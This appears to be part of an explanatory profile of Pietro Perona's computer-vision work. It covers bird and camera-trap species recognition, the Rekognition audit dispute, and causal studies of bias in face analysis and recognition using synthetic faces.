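*Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010), by Branson, Perona, Belongie and others, put the division of labour into practice as a game of twenty questions. The program estimated the probability of each species from a photograph. It then asked the user the question that would narrow the list most, such as whether the belly was white, and updated the probabilities, allowing for mistaken answers. Computer vision alone identified the right species about a fifth of the time. Adding a user's answers made it far more accurate, and computer vision cut the average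 number of questions from about 11 to between six and seven.

For NABirds, a 2015 dataset of 48,562 photographs in 555 categories, Van Horn, Perona and colleagues found that volunteers interested in birds labelled images more accurately than paid workers on Mechanical Turk, and did it for free. They also estimated that about 4% of the bird labels in the earlier Caltech collection and in ImageNet were wrong.

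### Who made Merlin and iNaturalist?

Visipedia contributed the photo recognition to iNaturalist and Merlin Bird ID, but other people created both apps. Caltech's research page on Perona overstates Visipedia's role by stating that it "has produced two smart device apps".

The Cornell Lab of Ornithology released Merlin in January 2014. At first the app worked without using photos. It asked where and when the user saw the bird, and about its size, colours and behaviour, then listed likely species. In June 2015, Visipedia and the Cornell Lab launched a web photo identifier covering 400 North American species, which later became part of the app. The user drew a box around the bird and clicked on its bill, eye and tail. Cornell added Merlin's popular sound recognition in 2021, so not all of the app's success is due to its photo identifier.

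iNaturalist is older than Visipedia's datasets. Nate Agrin, Jessica Kline and Ken-ichi Ueda built it in 2008 as a master's project at Berkeley, and for years it relied entirely on its members to identify each other's photographs. Automatic suggestions arrived in 2017, and Visipedia researchers, especially Grant Van Horn, helped develop them. iNaturalist's own staff have trained later versions.

Identifications by iNaturalist members also gave the researchers a dataset of 859,000 pictures covering more than 5,000 species, which they published with iNaturalist staff. Unlike Caltech-101, the dataset was as uneven as amateurs' records of nature, with thousands of photographs of common species and a few of rare ones. The best single model in their tests named the right species 67% of the time and did worst on species with few pictures.

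### New places and rare species

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) examined a problem similar to that of the car model that relied on shadows, this time in photographs of wild animals. The photographs came from camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when something moves. They suit a study of backgrounds because the scene hardly changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the angle. The researchers used about 58,000 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained programs on pictures from ten of the locations, then tested them on new pictures from the same places and on pictures from locations not used in training.

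| What the classifier received | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | about 19% | about 41% |
| Only the area around the animal | about 8% | about 20% |

Cropping away most of the background lowered the error in both cases, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, so the background can't be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera angle and distance also vary from site to site. Programs that only had to find the animal, without naming it, lost much less accuracy. The figure for familiar locations is misleading for ecologists, because a new study usually means new cameras in new places.

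The paper opens with a commercial system that recognised cows in an alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. Perona used the same example in the Amazon Science interview, which probably dates from 2021 or 2022, saying that machines had "a terrible time" with a cow on a beach, even when it was in the middle of the picture. He also said that a program with 10,000 pictures of each species would beat a person, but that a person, unlike a machine, could learn a new species from three to five pictures. Rare cases mattered more to him than common ones. He argued that an eye doctor needs no help with the 10 or 20 retinal diseases seen every day but might well need it with the 600 or so others.

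His own research supported the pessimism at the time. In *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017), Van Horn and Perona had found that accuracy on bird species fell steeply as training pictures became scarce. Plenty of pictures of common species barely helped with rare ones, so neural networks in 2017 showed almost none of the benefit that the one-shot papers had looked for in 2003.

AI models have since overcome those limits. General-purpose models routinely describe a cow on a beach correctly. In *BioCLIP*, Stevens, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, on 10 million pictures of more than 450,000 kinds of organism. They then tested it on 400 rare species kept out of the training data. Given only the species' names, it picked the right one about 38% of the time. One labelled picture per species raised that to about 45%, and five raised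 it to about 66%. Its 2025 successor was trained on 214 million pictures and does considerably better. Learning earlier categories now helps a great deal with new ones, though these models needed hundreds of thousands of categories, while Li, Fergus and Perona had used three.

Camera-trap software has improved too. Google trained SpeciesNet, which it released as open source in 2025, on more than 65 million images. SpeciesNet first runs MegaDetector, a program Beery helped create, to find the animal, and then classifies the cropped picture. Ecologists still check a sample by hand when they set up cameras somewhere new.

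## How did he come to work on algorithmic bias, and what has he found and argued?

Perona's group had learned from its animal pictures that a background can mislead both a program and the people testing it. In a July 2020 paper, Perona, Guha Balakrishnan, Yuanjun Xiong and Wei Xia made a similar argument about software that analyses human faces. By then Amazon, where Perona also worked, had been in a public dispute over its own face software for a year and a half. He doesn't seem to have published his reasons for taking up the subject, and the timing doesn't establish that the dispute was one of them.

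The difference between face analysis and face recognition was central to the dispute. Face analysis means predicting attributes such as gender or age from a picture of a face. Face recognition means deciding whose face a picture shows, or whether two pictures show the same person. A shop might use face analysis to estimate how many of its customers are women, while police might use face recognition to look for a suspect.

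In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of three companies' face analysis programs. They collected politicians' portraits from the websites of the parliaments of Finland, Iceland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, and had the programs guess each politician's gender. The programs made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on any other group.

### The dispute over Rekognition

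Buolamwini and Deborah Raji then repeated the test with newer versions of the three programs and added programs from two more companies, one of them Amazon. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that Amazon's Rekognition misjudged gender in 8.66% of all the portraits and 31.37% of those of darker-skinned women. The original three companies had meanwhile cut their error rates for that group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Since the portraits hadn't changed, much of the error must have depended on the software.

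Amazon replied within days. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at AWS, argued that the audit was misleading because it used face analysis to judge face recognition. The two are separate features with different technology and training data. He also objected that the auditors had used an outdated version and had not reported their confidence threshold, the score above which a user accepts the program's answer. AWS had run its own gender test on more than 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. It had also compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at its recommended threshold of 99%. But a strict threshold also makes a program miss more true matches, and Wood did not report how many were missed.

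The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, took Amazon's side in *Note to Press* (2019), which accused newspapers of confusing the two tasks. Many researchers disagreed, and 26 of them called on Amazon on 3 April 2019 to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to The Star's *Amazon schooled on AI facial technology by Turing Award winner* (2019). They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who had recently left AWS.

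According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the signatories argued that bias in one feature was a reason to worry about the other. They pointed out that a sheriff's office using Rekognition had admitted to ignoring the recommended threshold. They also objected that Wood had sorted people by ethnicity, whereas the audit had sorted them by skin type. Anandkumar argued in an interview that August, Frontline's *Anima Anandkumar*, that guessing gender is easier than identifying a person, so a system that fails at the first will probably do poorly at the second.

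Wood was right that an error rate for gender isn't an error rate for identity. Anandkumar's inference isn't certain, since a program can compare two faces without assigning a gender to them. But the same gaps in training data can cause errors in both face analysis and face recognition. Amazon was also selling face analysis, so the audit's result mattered whatever it implied about recognition. In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. In Marketplace's *Why the racism in facial recognition software probably can't be fixed* (2020), Buolamwini attributed the moratorium to public pressure.

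Perona's part in this is unclear. Amazon Science's profile from late 2017 lists surveillance among the uses of the vision services he was to help create, but doesn't mention Rekognition.

### Why hair length mattered

The following month, Perona and his colleagues returned from face recognition to the gender test in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020). They asked whether skin colour had caused the errors or was merely correlated with something else in the portraits that had.

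Gender Shades was an observational study, which means it used images as the researchers found them. Attributes often vary together in such images. In this study, few of the male politicians had long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. If a program treats short hair as a sign of a man, most of the women it misclassifies will therefore have dark skin, even if it ignores skin colour.

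The effect can be large. Suppose a program misjudges 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women in a test have short hair, but only 10% of the light-skinned women do, the error rates will be 16.4% for dark-skinned women and 3.8% for light-skinned women.

Perona (2023), in *Responsible AI*, slides for a summer school in Modena, made the same point with deaths from Covid-19. Britain had recorded about 325 deaths per 100,000 people and Rwanda about 11, but it would be rash to conclude that ethnicity explained the gap. This is a fair warning about causes, but a woman whom a program takes for a man has the same complaint whether the reason is her skin or her hair.

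### The 2020 experiment

In an experimental study, the researcher changes one attribute and tries to hold the others fixed. Researchers can't do this with real politicians, so Balakrishnan and colleagues generated artificial faces with StyleGAN2, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. Small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the face.

The researchers first had to find out which changes affected which attribute. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate each one for skin colour, hair length, gender, age and other attributes. They then used the ratings to calculate which direction of change in the numbers altered each attribute most.

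These directions overlapped at first, so that shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. The researchers corrected each direction so that moving along it would leave their estimates of the other attributes unchanged. They could then make a transect, a grid of faces in which chosen attributes change step by step while the others are meant to stay constant. Leaving out a scaling factor, each face in the grid is

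image = G(z₀ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃)

G is the generator, and z₀ is a starting point that is neutral in skin colour, hair length and gender. The v's are the corrected directions for these attributes, and the c's set how far to move along each. With two settings per attribute, each starting point gives a set of eight matched faces, such as a light-skinned woman with short hair and the same face with darker skin. The team made 1,000 of these sets.

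Mechanical Turk workers then rated all 8,000 pictures, because the generator didn't always produce what the researchers intended. If most raters saw a man where the researchers had wanted a woman, the picture counted as a man. Each picture in the study received 40 ratings, five for each of seven attributes and five for how fake it looked, for a total of about 520,000. The team removed fake-looking and ambiguous pictures, then those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

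They tested two gender classifiers they had trained themselves, one on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be more balanced. On a recreated set of the parliamentary portraits, both did significantly worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the artificial faces, both still made more mistakes on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones. But changing the skin colour while keeping hair length and gender the same made no consistent difference.

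To separate the attributes further, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each one changes the odds of a mistake while the others stay fixed:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Here p is the probability of a mistake, and each x is 1 if the face has a certain trait, such as a beard, and 0 if it doesn't. A β far from zero means that the trait has a large effect on p. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

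The two methods lead to different changes to the training images. An engineer who trusts the test on politicians would add dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children and possibly more old people.

### How much the experiment settles

The study didn't test Rekognition or any other commercial product. The researchers said they wanted models that others could rebuild, whereas a company can change its service without notice. That is a reasonable choice, but it means nobody knows whether hair length explains Amazon's 31.37%. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024), which Perona wrote with Hausladen, Knott and others, cited the experiment as finding that bias in the test sets better explained the early results on commercial programs. That overstates the result, since the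 experiment showed only that two research models with a similar pattern of errors were not responding to skin colour.

All four authors listed AWS as an affiliation, and their conclusion was convenient for a company that critics had accused of selling racially biased software. That is a reason to check the work closely, which is fairly easy because the paper describes the method in detail and reports several of its flaws.

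One important flaw is that when the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise her as a woman, which would hide any difficulty it had with her face. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings, so they couldn't correct for it. They also found that lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which probably helps explain why long hair caused no extra mistakes on men. The generator had also learned mostly from white faces. The finding on skin colour is therefore less secure than the finding that hair length matters for women.

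Even if the finding is right, observational tests, which use real photographs, remain necessary. If dark-skinned women in some population wear their hair short more often, a program that relies on hair will make more errors on them. Lawyers call this disparate impact, the greater harm to one group from a rule or system that treats everyone alike on paper. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that observational tests give useful information about disparate impact, though only in the population tested.

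### Later studies of face recognition

Perona did find racial bias when he applied the experimental method to face recognition. For *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan created 600 artificial people, divided equally among Black, white and East Asian men and women. They varied each one's pose, lighting, age and expression to produce 10,200 pictures, which they combined into 48,000 pairs. A quarter of the pairs were meant to show the same person, and the rest showed different people of the same race and gender, who are the hardest to tell apart.

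An artificial person has no true identity, so nine people judged whether each pair looked like the same person. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other five. They then measured how often three publicly available recognition models rejected a matching pair or accepted a non-matching one. All three were more accurate on white faces than on Black and East Asian ones. One did especially badly on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the age changed.

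Perona still listed AWS as an affiliation on this paper, so the method can't simply be a way of clearing the industry. The result doesn't contradict the 2020 study, because the models perform a different task and the later study varied race, including the shape of the face, while the earlier one varied only skin colour. The later study does have a weakness. Liang and colleagues used an existing classifier to label race and gender when they worked out how to alter the faces. The earlier team had warned that a classifier's own biases can enter the method this way, and had tried to avoid it. People checked the finished pictures, which reduces the risk.

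Perona has also looked for cheaper ways to test face recognition on real photographs, where the main expense is having people confirm who is in each picture. In 2022 he, Alexandra Chouldechova and others published a method that estimates error rates with few or no identity labels, using patterns in the confidence scores that programs give to pairs of faces.

Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) built on that work in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*. Their program searches the web for a name and collects recent pictures, many of which show somebody else. Several recognition services then score the similarity of every pair of faces. Pictures of the right person score highly against one another and form a large cluster, while pictures of other people match almost nothing. The program finds the cluster for each service and settles disagreements by majority vote.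 Its labels agreed with those of a human annotator, who had needed 200 hours, about 99.5% of the time for celebrities and 97.8% for Olympic athletes.

This time Perona and his co-authors tested Amazon's Rekognition, along with Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram. Rekognition and Verigram were among the three most accurate services, but both had markedly higher error rates for Asian women among the celebrities. The celebrity list had only ten names in each demographic group, so a few unusual people could have produced that gap. The pattern was also different among the athletes, and the researchers suspected that much of the apparent bias came from the test pictures. They concluded that the field needs both observational and experimental tests for now.

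### Social judgments in CLIP

People often judge wrongly from a photograph whether a stranger is friendly or competent. Perona, the economist Colin Camerer, Carina Hausladen and Manuel Knott asked whether a vision-language model makes similar judgments, and whether race, gender and age affect them. In *Kaleidoscope Vision*, a Caltech Magazine article from spring 2025, Julia Ehlert Nair gives Perona's example of how such a test can go wrong. If the older people in the pictures are politicians, who smile for official portraits, and the younger ones are medical school applicants trying to look serious, a model may seem to rate older people more favorably when it is only responding to smiles.

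Hausladen and colleagues therefore used 18,000 artificial faces made with Liang's method. They tested CLIP, a widely used model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a matching picture and sentence get similar lists. For each face, they measured the similarity to a sentence such as "a photo of a friendly person" and subtracted the similarity to "a photo of a person". This corrected for CLIP matching some groups more closely than others even to the neutral sentence.

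Whether a person smiled affected the scores more than age did, and lighting mattered about as much as age. Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group when frowning and the highest when smiling broadly. Age also had an unusual effect on their warmth scores, which fell from youth to middle age and then rose, while those of white women rose and then fell.

These patterns largely disappeared when the researchers used two standard collections of real photographs. They argue that uncontrolled differences in smiles, poses and lighting had hidden the bias. Better control made an apparent racial difference vanish in 2020 but exposed one here, so the method doesn't push results in a single direction. The effect may instead be too small to matter in ordinary photographs, or it may depend partly on how the generator draws faces. The artificial faces resembled the real ones on several summary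 measures, which is evidence against the generator explanation but doesn't rule it out. The study also covered only one version of CLIP, and it measured similarity scores, not decisions about people.

### His views on fairness and regulation

Perona doesn't think engineers should decide what counts as fair. One definition in his Modena slides is

P(y = 1 | x, c) = P(y = 1 | x)

Here y is an outcome, such as getting a job, x is what a person has done or can do, and c is a protected attribute such as gender. Under the formula, c must make no difference to the person's chances once x is known. Other definitions compare error rates between groups, and Perona told the students that a system cannot satisfy all of them at once.

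His main example was software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would reoffend. The software labels 40 men and 16 women as high risk, and three quarters of those labelled in each group do reoffend. By that measure it treats men and women equally, but it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 men who would not reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 such women (5%). When two groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can make both measures equal across the groups, except in special cases. Perona concluded on his slide, "Society decides criterion, AI implements it".

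He is more optimistic than many critics of face recognition, because he compares the software with human judgment. His slides mention Ronald Cotton, who spent more than ten years in prison after Jennifer Thompson wrongly identified him as her attacker. Perona argues that engineers can measure a program's bias and correct it, which is much harder with a witness or a judge. "If we do things right, our algorithms will be better than we are," he told Nair. That depends on someone running the tests and acting on the results, and the Rekognition dispute shows how strongly a company may resist an outside audit.

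Perona told Nair that engineers can supply numbers, but that the law and elected leaders have to determine what is fair in each setting. He wants rules that limit the risks of AI without blocking its many good uses. He thinks this is difficult because few voters or policymakers understand how the technology works.

He responds to that mainly by teaching. He includes lectures on responsible AI in his technical courses, with stories of projects that went wrong, and wants Caltech to teach AI to all its students. At Modena he told the young researchers that their duties were to follow the law, aim for large benefits to people and the planet, consider both the good and bad outcomes of their work, and take part in public debate.
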